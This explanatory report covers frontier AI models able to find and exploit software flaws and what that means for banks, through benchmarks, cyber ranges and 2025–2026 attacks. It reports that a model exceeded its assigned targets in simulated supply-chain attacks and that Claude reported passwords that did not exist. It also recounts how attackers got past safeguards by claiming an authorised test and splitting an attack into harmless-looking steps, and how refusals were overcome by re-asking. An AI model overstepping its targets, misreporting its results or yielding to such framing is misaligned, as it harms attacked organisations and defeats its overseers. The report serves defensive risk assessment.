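# AI-accelerated cyberattacks: how banks and security vendors prepare for AI models that can hack

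## What are cyber-capable AI models, and why do they worry banks?

A cyber-capable AI model can find security flaws in software, write working attacks that exploit them, or carry out parts of a break-in largely by itself. These models are general-purpose systems that people also use to draft letters and write programs, and their ability to attack software came with their ability to write it. The best known is Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The AI company Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

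Banks use those operating systems and browsers too. They also rely heavily on having time to respond, because flaws used to be hard to find and slow to turn into attacks. The history of a single flaw shows where that time comes from and how a model can eliminate it.

### The life of a flaw

In this example, the company, the flaw and the dates are made up, but the stages are typical. A company sells the same payments program to a few hundred banks. The program requires one clerk to enter a large transfer and a second to approve it. A programmer later adds a screen where a clerk can correct typing mistakes after approval, but doesn't notice that the screen also accepts a new receiving account. One person can then redirect an approved payment.

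The error is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Because it doesn't cause a crash, nobody looks for it, and flaws like this can go unnoticed for a very long time. One that Anthropic reported in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

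Until the supplier learns about it, the flaw in the payments program is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. This is the attacker's first and best opening. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole, points out in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that defenders at this stage have no patch to install and no known traces of an attack to search for. The attacker still needs an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. Besides knowing about the correction screen, he has to get onto the bank's network, pass for a clerk and change the account number at the right moment.

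Suppose instead that a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw first. She reports it privately to the supplier, which by custom gets time to write a repair before she publishes. That period is often as long as 90 days for severe flaws, according to the ESRB. An attacker could still learn of the flaw during this time, but only by finding it independently or stealing her report. On day 80, the supplier sends its customers a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw.

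The patch also reveals the flaw. Anyone who has the old and new versions can compare them, see which lines changed, work out the mistake, and then attack every bank that still runs the old version. Banks don't install the patch immediately because the payments program is connected to the ledger, the fraud checks and other banks' systems. Each bank's staff first test the patch on a copy, get the change approved and wait for a quiet weekend. Suppose this takes 20 days.

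The danger of those 20 days depends on the attacker's speed. If a skilled team needs four weeks to turn the patch into a working exploit, the bank finishes with eight days to spare. If the same work takes one day, the bank is vulnerable for 19 days. This period, when an attacker can use a flaw that the bank has not yet fixed or shielded, is the exposure window. Shielding here could be as simple as switching off the correction screen until the patch is installed. The bank does the same things in both cases, so even a bank that has reliably patched on schedule may no longer be protected.

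The ESRB writes that current frontier models can "reportedly" compress the whole sequence to significantly less than a day. It adds that some flaws may have no safe window, because attackers can reverse-engineer a patch faster than any institution can test and install it. It also acknowledges that data on real-world use of the models are limited.

### What the models add

Finding and exploiting each opening in that story used to take rare skill. Few experts could find a flaw that years of review had missed, and fewer could build a reliable attack on it. Criminals who could do both had plenty of targets, so most flaws in most banks went unexploited.

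*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for security flaws. They place a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and give the model a paragraph of plain English asking it to find a flaw. The model reads the code, forms hypotheses about where it might fail, and runs the program to test them. It drops the wrong hypotheses and refines the rest, then either reports that it found nothing or describes the flaw and shows that it can be exploited. The researchers run many copies at once, each on a different file, and use another copy to check whether reported flaws are real and worth attention.

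For the payments program, one such hypothesis would be that somebody can edit a transfer after approval. The model would try this on a test copy, confirm that the altered payment goes out, and report the flaw. A careful human reviewer could do the same, but she would have to think of checking that screen, among several hundred thousand lines of code and alongside her other work. A hundred copies of a model can go through every file overnight. The person instructing the model also needs little skill. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for a serious type of attack in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning.

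An AI model that works in this way, using tools to carry out a series of steps towards a goal, is called an agent. The whole series matters more to a bank than any one step. A thief who wants to use the correction screen might start with a contractor's stolen password, move through a badly configured internal server, and finally reach a clerk's workstation. None of these weaknesses is a catastrophe alone. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write that they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to combine such pieces into a complete attack.

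Hacking also suits AI agents rather well. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, the institution that serves the world's central banks, describes an attack as a sequence of defined stages, each of which produces logs, error messages or code that a model can read. A model can use this feedback to tell whether each attempt worked and correct itself, in a way it could not if it were judging whether a merger is wise.

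Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. More than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched at the time of the announcement, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders could not check them. The British government's AI Security Institute provides some independent support. It ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up over its predecessors. The number of flaws found also differs from the number of usable attacks. Carlini and colleagues themselves thought that the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

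### One skill for attack and defence

The work is the same for a researcher and a thief until the last step. Both want to know whether the correction screen accepts a new account number, and both want a demonstration. The researcher then sends the result to the supplier, while the thief keeps it. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made it better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A month earlier, the company had described its previous model as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That gap closed within one generation of models, so it would be unwise to plan on having a model that can only fix flaws.

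When security researchers began using fuzzers (programs that feed software random input until something breaks) on a large scale, people feared they would help attackers. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a routine part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect the same to happen eventually with language models, after a transition that they say may be tumultuous.

The transition concerns banks now because defenders have a harder task than attackers. Aldasoro and colleagues write that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. An attacker can also try again after a failed attempt, but a bad patch could stop a bank from paying salaries. In a joint statement covered in Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026), the EU's three financial supervisory authorities similarly said that defenders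 must follow carefully validated procedures, while attackers need not.

Defenders can see the code before attackers do, an advantage that attackers cannot copy. If a model had reviewed the correction screen when the programmer wrote it, it could have caught the mistake before any bank received the software, which would have prevented the zero-day and the 20-day wait for a patch. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) recommends using models this way in *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026). Reviewing new code does not help with the decades of software that banks already run.

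### Why banks are a special case

A lot of that software is old. Reuters' *Analysis-AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* (2026) quotes security specialists on how banks connect modern tools to decades-old systems that engineers have altered many times. One of them, Costin Raiu, said that a model like Mythos "would have a field day" with certain IBM systems. The ESRB, which unlike security vendors has no commercial reason to sound alarmed, also lists old systems among the things that hold defenders back, because their designers often did not have security in mind and it is hard to add afterwards.

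Banks are also exposed through their suppliers. The realistic part of the invented example is that several hundred banks bought the same payments program. Naresh Raheja, a consultant who used to work for a US bank regulator, told Reuters that many banks use the same vendors and products. One exploit can therefore work against many of them at once. A thief may not even need to break into a bank. In 2025, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley all had to work out which customer data they had lost after intruders broke into a provider the three shared, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI, deepfakes, and supply chain compromise are rewriting the financial sector* (2026). The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) names a larger "blast radius", the amount of damage one breach can do, as the critical concern for financial stability.

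A payment system can't close for a day to repair its computers, as a factory can, because shoppers need to pay and companies need to pay wages. Regulators also set requirements for how banks test changes and keep services running. Each patch therefore carries a risk, because it could itself disrupt those services. The Bank of England warned in July that patching faster and more often raises the danger of disruption if firms manage the changes badly, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike took down computers around the world and cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion, according to estimates that the ESRB cites.

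Banks can shut down their systems, but only briefly, and customers notice. Daniele Tonella, chief technology officer of the Dutch bank ING, said in December that his staff turn systems off at the first sign of trouble, because the bank considers an intrusion worse than a few hours without a service (PYMNTS, *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks*, 2026). That same week, the French bank BRED shut its online banking and its app after an attack on 1 December, and began to restore them two days later.

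Stolen money is also hard to recover because it moves quickly. If the thief in the example redirects a payment on Friday evening, he may have passed it through several other accounts before anyone compares the records on Monday. Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026) describes an Australian case from 2023 in which intruders got into about 257 accounts at a business of Bendigo and Adelaide Bank. The bank never recovered A$140,110 of the roughly A$490,000 in transactions, and it repaid the customers itself. The intruders used a simple password that 1,598 accounts shared, which shows that thieves do not always need a frontier model. The sums are far bigger on the large platforms where institutions pay one another and settle trades, and Aldasoro and colleagues warn that disruptions there can be hard to detect and to unwind.

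Banks especially depend on confidence because depositors leave their money there expecting to get it back on request. The ESRB fears that repeated or simultaneous outages, even short ones, could make banks look fragile and prompt people to move their money elsewhere. A bank whose depositors leave together is in trouble even if the hackers took nothing. The ESRB illustrates this risk with hypothetical scenarios rather than actual crises.

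### What happened in 2026

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, of which JPMorgan Chase was the only bank, and to more than 40 other organisations. The following week the model dominated the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Washington, where Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us", according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already called in the heads of the largest Wall Street banks. During the meetings, OpenAI offered a cyber version of its own model to vetted users. Its GPT-5.5, released within weeks of Mythos, did slightly better on the hardest of the British institute's short tests. Anthropic extended access to Mythos to more countries, suspended it because of US export controls,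 and by 6 October had resumed it and expanded it into a programme with three tiers. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reported that seven South Korean financial firms disclosed leaks affecting more than 67,000 people in early October, and that investigators found traces of a freely available AI hacking agent on a server they linked to the attacks. In November the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa disclosed fraudulent transfers of more than €100 million, though Türkiye Gazetesi's *Siber pandemi korkusu* does not attribute the theft to AI. On 26 November the ESRB's General Board ranked cyber risk as the most serious systemic threat to the EU's financial system, according to newmoney's *ESRB*.

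## How good are the models at hacking, and how is that measured?

Researchers measure a model's hacking skill in three ways. They count the flaws it finds in real software. They score it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. They also record how far it gets in a cyber range, an artificial network for testing attackers or defenders.

If the invented payments program were real, having a model search it for flaws would show whether the model notices the faulty correction screen. In a benchmark, the model might get a description of the screen and have to find a working way to steal money through it. A range would be a mock bank, where the model starts on a contractor's laptop and has to reach the clerk's workstation by itself. A model can do well at one of these tests and badly at another. The range most closely resembles the attack a bank fears, but ranges take months to build and there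 are few of them.

### Flaws in real software

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on real programs partly because it had come close to full marks on most of their older tests. They also wanted to see whether it could find previously unknown flaws, which is good evidence of skill because the answers can't have been in the model's training data.

The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD shows how carefully code must be read to find such bugs. It was in the code that handles a receiving computer's confirmation of which pieces of a message have arrived. The code checked where a confirmed stretch ended but not where it began, which did no harm by itself. A second mistake could crash the machine, but only if one number was both below a certain point and above another. That is impossible in ordinary arithmetic, but computers store these numbers in a fixed number of digits, and past a certain size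 they wrap round like a car's odometer. Because the code didn't check where the stretch began, an attacker could choose a starting number so far out that both comparisons came out true, and so crash the machine remotely as often as he liked.

The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg also came from two numbers coinciding. FFmpeg marks empty places in a table with a special value, and it counts the slices of each video frame with no upper limit. Ordinary frames have a handful of slices, but if somebody builds a frame with tens of thousands, the count reaches the special value. The program then treats an empty place as a real one and writes outside its memory. Random test files would almost never contain such a frame, which may be why millions of automated runs missed the flaw.

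Both of these flaws cause crashes. Anthropic's third example is closer to theft. Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, and combined them so that an ordinary user of a machine could take complete control of it. An attacker would first need to get onto the machine. The software's maintainers have since patched the flaws in all three examples.

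The searches were cheap by the standards of security work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings besides the old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues rightly say that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, since nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

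For errors of this type, the first check was a standard tool that detects whether the program really misused its memory, and the researchers had seen no false alarms from it on FFmpeg. Severity is harder to judge, so Anthropic hired professional security contractors to review the reports. In 198 reviewed reports, they gave the same severity rating as the model 89 per cent of the time and were within one level of it 98 per cent of the time. The claim of thousands of serious flaws assumes similar agreement on reports that the contractors had not yet reviewed. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but the contractors were working for the company that makes the model. For flaws that it couldn't yet describe, Anthropic published digital fingerprints of the documents so that outsiders can later confirm that it had them in April.

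Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides a better check because its own engineers had to accept each flaw as real and write the fix. Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified, according to the Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had led to 22 such fixes two versions earlier. Mozilla worked with Anthropic on both searches, so it isn't disinterested, but it had little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own product.

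Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. The gain was in quantity and speed. A self-published summary, *Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs*, notes that some of the 271 were weaknesses in the browser's inner layers of protection, which an attacker would have to combine with something else to break into a computer.

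Nobody knows how many flaws Firefox contained, so 271 could be most of them or a small part. The count also doesn't measure how often the model read a faulty file and missed the flaw.

### Benchmarks

Benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds on a fixed set of tasks. In CyberGym, for example, a model gets a description of an old flaw in an open-source program and must produce an input that triggers it. Anthropic cited the results as further evidence of a substantial gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Descriptions of old flaws, and sometimes exploits for them, are on the internet, so a model may recall an answer it appears to work out. This could raise scores considerably. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released in September, scored 100 per cent on one benchmark and 39 per cent on a version without historical flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post that takes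 its figures from OpenAI's announcement. Memory may not account for the whole drop, since the new problems could also be harder.

Carlini and colleagues separately measured how well the models turn a known flaw into an exploit. They gave both Anthropic models flaws that Mozilla had already patched in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway to control in 29 other attempts. This is probably the clearest sign of how much changed between the two models, because both had the same task and there is little doubt about whether an exploit works.

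ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a similar test that uses 41 recent flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome. It gives credit for each stage of an attack, from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program, to running the attacker's own code. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The British and American government institutes that ran the test found that these models reached the final stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32 per cent without ever reaching the final stage, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A model can therefore earn about a third of the marks without completing a single attack, so a percentage is not much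 use to a bank unless it comes with an explanation of how points are earned.

The security company Irregular tried to avoid the problem of memory by using current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaw. It gives the model a goal that Irregular can verify, such as changing a particular record, and lets it choose how to get there. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests, carried out with OpenAI, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 of these challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found and exploited several zero-days during the tests. One was in a widely used database system and let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it. Another was in a common browser, although Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would need a further flaw to escape it.

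Irregular sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty, but what is hard for people is evidently a poor guide to what is hard for a model. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while Sol did slightly better on the hard ones than on the easy ones. The prediction did hold for the top category, where neither model solved any of the seven challenges (the figure of seven comes from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

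Irregular also has a benchmark of longer, multi-stage operations, CyScenarioBench, on which Astra averaged 59 per cent and Sol 27 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 76.3 per cent for that model and 61.7 per cent for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. Most public figures for Anthropic's later models come from the company itself. According to a footnote, each laboratory's scores come from different tasks, so the scores can show that Anthropic's models improved, but not whether they are better than OpenAI's.

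In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the general public, scored 67.6 per cent once the company removed its safeguards, more than the restricted Mythos 5.1. By then, the public model differed from the one for vetted specialists largely in its safeguards.

### Cyber ranges

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections, to test whether a model can combine separate hacking skills. A full attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in from outside.

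In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

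Within weeks AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a network with industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part. The two versions had the same name, so a bank can't assume that a test result for a named model describes the version in use a month later.

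The Last Ones had no active defenders and lacked many of the usual security tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. This matters a lot for how a bank should read the results, because an attacker who fails on an unwatched network loses only computing time and can try again. If each try has a 30 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, five tries give him a better than 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a watched network, the first clumsy try may alert the security staff, who can disconnect the machine and change the passwords.

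AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks after somebody had gained access. The Last Ones is much closer to the network of a small supplier with one overworked administrator than to that of a large bank with a security team on duty at night, but the bank may depend on such a supplier.

There is less evidence on how well the models avoid detection. On the evasion tasks in Irregular's tests, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51, so there was practically no progress while almost everything else improved. One vendor's small set of tasks is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that models have improved faster at breaking in than at avoiding detection.

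### A harder range

AISI had laid out a path for the attacker to find in The Last Ones, which was the obvious objection to that range. AISI's next ranges were harder, and the hardest, Zero Energy, had no deliberate path. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

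On 1 December AISI announced that two models had solved Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and a twelfth stopped because of an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the models found routes AISI's staff had not intentionally put there, and that AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

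The network belongs to a fictional company with valuable research. It has separately administered parts for business, systems management and research, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators and automatic security software on the machines. AISI gave the models no login, only the objective of obtaining the secret that controls the research part. The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. None of the earlier ranges had produced this behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older Astra.

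AISI's list of caveats is long, and several of them matter to a bank:

- The range had automatic security software but no people or AI system responding to alerts.
- AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked the patches that suppliers had issued from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

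The last of these means that the result shows what a model can do from inside, but little about whether it can get in. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will change the next version so that it can test starts from outside and inside separately.

Other differences make the range harder to attack than a real company. Zero Energy was small and tidy, with no old systems that staff avoid changing and no employees who open malicious attachments. Banks have many of both. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation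 or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

That reading seems fair. Zero Energy rules out the reassuring explanation of the April results, that the models were only following a path laid out for them. The main obstacle still untested is a bank's security staff.

### How fast the models improve

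AISI also uses its shorter tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, and has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks. It then uses a model's results across all the tasks to calculate a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a small allowance, so that it can compare old models with new ones.

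In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models can handle doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The difference matters for planning. If models can handle one-hour tasks today, in a year they would handle tasks of just under three hours at the slower rate and nearly six hours at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI couldn't measure by how much, because it had too few long tasks. Only six take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the token limit. AISI doesn't know whether the two models were an isolated jump from the trend or the start of an even faster one.

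The February estimate is fairly robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on general software work, imply 4.2 months over a similar period. Neither series includes defended systems. A bank can infer that last year's assessment of attackers is probably out of date, but not when its own defences will fail.

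### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

AI companies also have to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger precautions. OpenAI does this with its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of ability. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

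On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert opinion. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it called Astra its first model at that level.

Whether Astra meets the definition depends on what counts as "hardened", which has no agreed measure. Socket, a security vendor, reports that in OpenAI's expert-led tests Astra built a working exploit against a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. Both can be true. Zero Energy, three months later, supports the designation better than either, because the models there had little more than a goal and invented their own methods, though again no one was defending. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs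 unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had meanwhile reported that Astra went beyond its assigned targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

A Critical label is best read as a decision about precautions. OpenAI wrote the definition, ran many of the tests and made the judgement. It has reasons to rate a model too low or too high, since a high rating brings costs and delays but also advertises a powerful product.

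### How far behind are the open-weight models?

The safeguards companies put on their closed models become much less effective at preventing misuse once an open-weight model can do the same things, because anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model outside its developer's control. In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, it looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

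AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the two open-weight models it examined, both Chinese, trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the range, where it fell below a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released. The open models seem weaker at long operations, although AISI considers the range results less solid evidence because it has so few ranges.

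GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were also cheaper to run than the Claude models. A full-length attempt on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had forecast that Chinese models would take longer to catch up, 6 to 12 months. The two ranges overlap only at 6 to 7 months, but they don't flatly contradict each other, because AISI compared open models with closed ones from February 2026 and earlier, before the jump that Mythos Preview brought. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Amodei's figure was a forecast, and his company competes with the Chinese developers.

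Kimi K3 was an early test of both estimates. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July, a little over three months after the Mythos announcement, and planned to publish the model for download later that month. It finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview in April. On that measure, the delay was shorter than either AISI or Amodei had suggested. But K3 averaged only 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models by then, and it produced no complete exploit on ExploitBench. This suggests that an open model could occasionally finish an undefended range before it could write reliable attacks on a modern browser.

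By December the NCSC was assuming a delay of 4 to 6 months. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security. If he is right, banks have months to prepare for attackers who can run such a model on their own machines, where no company can refuse their requests or close their accounts.

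## What have attackers using AI done to banks so far?

In the autumn of 2026, attackers using AI stole customer data from South Korean banks and, according to India's cybersecurity agency, moved money out of Indian financial firms. A theft from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa happened in the same weeks, but nobody has shown publicly that it involved AI. The best-documented attacks used cheap, publicly available models weaker than Mythos. The attackers mostly got in through side systems and suppliers.

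### A precedent from 2025

After noticing unusual activity in September 2025, Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, its program for running AI agents, to attack about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. Knutsson reports in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that a few of the attacks succeeded and that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value, while the human operators mainly approved major decisions.

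The attackers got round Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was helping a security team with an authorised test, and by dividing the attack into steps that each looked harmless. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not exist or presented public information as secret, so the attackers couldn't trust its reports without checking them.

The evidence of AI use is very direct, since the attack ran on Anthropic's own service. Outsiders have much less evidence about who the group was. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) points out that Anthropic did not reveal how it had traced the attack to China.

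By June 2026, attackers were using ready-made tools to carry out attacks with AI. Testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) describes a suspected Chinese group that attacked Asian technology firms with an AI agent built from open-source tools and a memory system. The group also used a penetration-testing framework in which several agents looked for flaws and checked them.

### How ARTEX works

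Most of the later cases involve ARTEX, a program for penetration tests, which are authorised simulated attacks that look for ways into a system. A Chinese security engineer published it in July 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so a human operator connects it to one such as DeepSeek, GPT or Claude and types a goal in ordinary language. The model then directs several agents, which look for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and use the results to choose the next step.

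A bank can have good reasons to run ARTEX against its own systems. ARTEX also helps criminals, because it provides the software around the model that the 2025 group had to build itself.

The engineer withdrew the program on 8 October after reports of abuse and denied any part in the attacks. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that others had already made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub by then, and that over 1,600 control consoles were visible on the internet in early November. Some of those consoles presumably belong to legitimate testers.

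Amazon recorded ARTEX agents active on its decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November. In the most prominent campaign, attackers stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI models and used them to search for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Stolen keys let attackers run AI models at the customers' expense.

### The South Korean breaches

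Between 28 September and 3 October, somebody attacked at least six large South Korean banks from a shared internet address. NH NongHyup and Woori kept the attacker out. Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Hana and BNK Busan lost data, and three smaller lenders reported breaches at about the same time. News reports around the world have repeated a figure of 67,000 people, which is the sum of what these seven firms disclosed.

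| Firm | System entered | People or records affected | Shared address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinhan Bank | Enquiry service for loan brokers | about 25,000 customers | yes |
| KB Kookmin Bank | Mobile work system for staff | 119 customers | yes |
| Hana Bank | Sales support system | 89 customers | yes |
| BNK Busan Bank | Mobile sales system for staff | 11 outside developers | yes |
| Yegaram Savings Bank | Server with customer data | about 40,000 customers | no |
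| Welcome Savings Bank | – | 2,200 corporate records | no |
| Hyundai Capital | Enquiry page for mortgage brokers | 146 brokers | no |

Seoul Shinmun's *‘중국 AI’ 손에 쥔 해커… 벌써, 7개 금융 털렸다* (2026) gives the exact total as 67,565, which includes 2,200 company records and so isn't strictly a number of people. Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the three firms that the attackers reached from other addresses. The authorities thought the methods there were similar, but they had linked only the six banks to a single attacker. The four breached banks in that group lost the data of about 25,200 people.

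By 14 October, 16 firms had reported incidents and the total had risen to about 100,000 leaked records, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘금융권 연쇄 해킹’ 피해 16곳으로 늘어… 정보 유출 10만건* (2026). Investigators were still trying to find out whether the same attacker was behind the later cases and whether AI was used in them.

They found no leak of account passwords or card numbers, and the amount of data leaked was small compared with other Korean breaches, such as the shopping company Coupang's loss of 33 million users' data the year before. But the Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, which a scammer could use to impersonate the bank when calling customers. South Korea's Financial Services Commission warned customers about phishing and loan scams on 6 October.

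The attacker mainly targeted systems that support bank staff and outside brokers. Seoul Shinmun's *‘동일 해커’, 중국 AI로 최소 6개 은행 공격…“증권·카드·보험까지 시도* (2026) explains that official vulnerability checks covered internet banking and other core systems but left these side systems to the banks. The side systems still held real customer data. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, compared the break-ins to a burglar using a window instead of the front door, and thought this was why the damage stayed limited. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, he also warned that the attacks might have been a trial run.

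#### The evidence for AI

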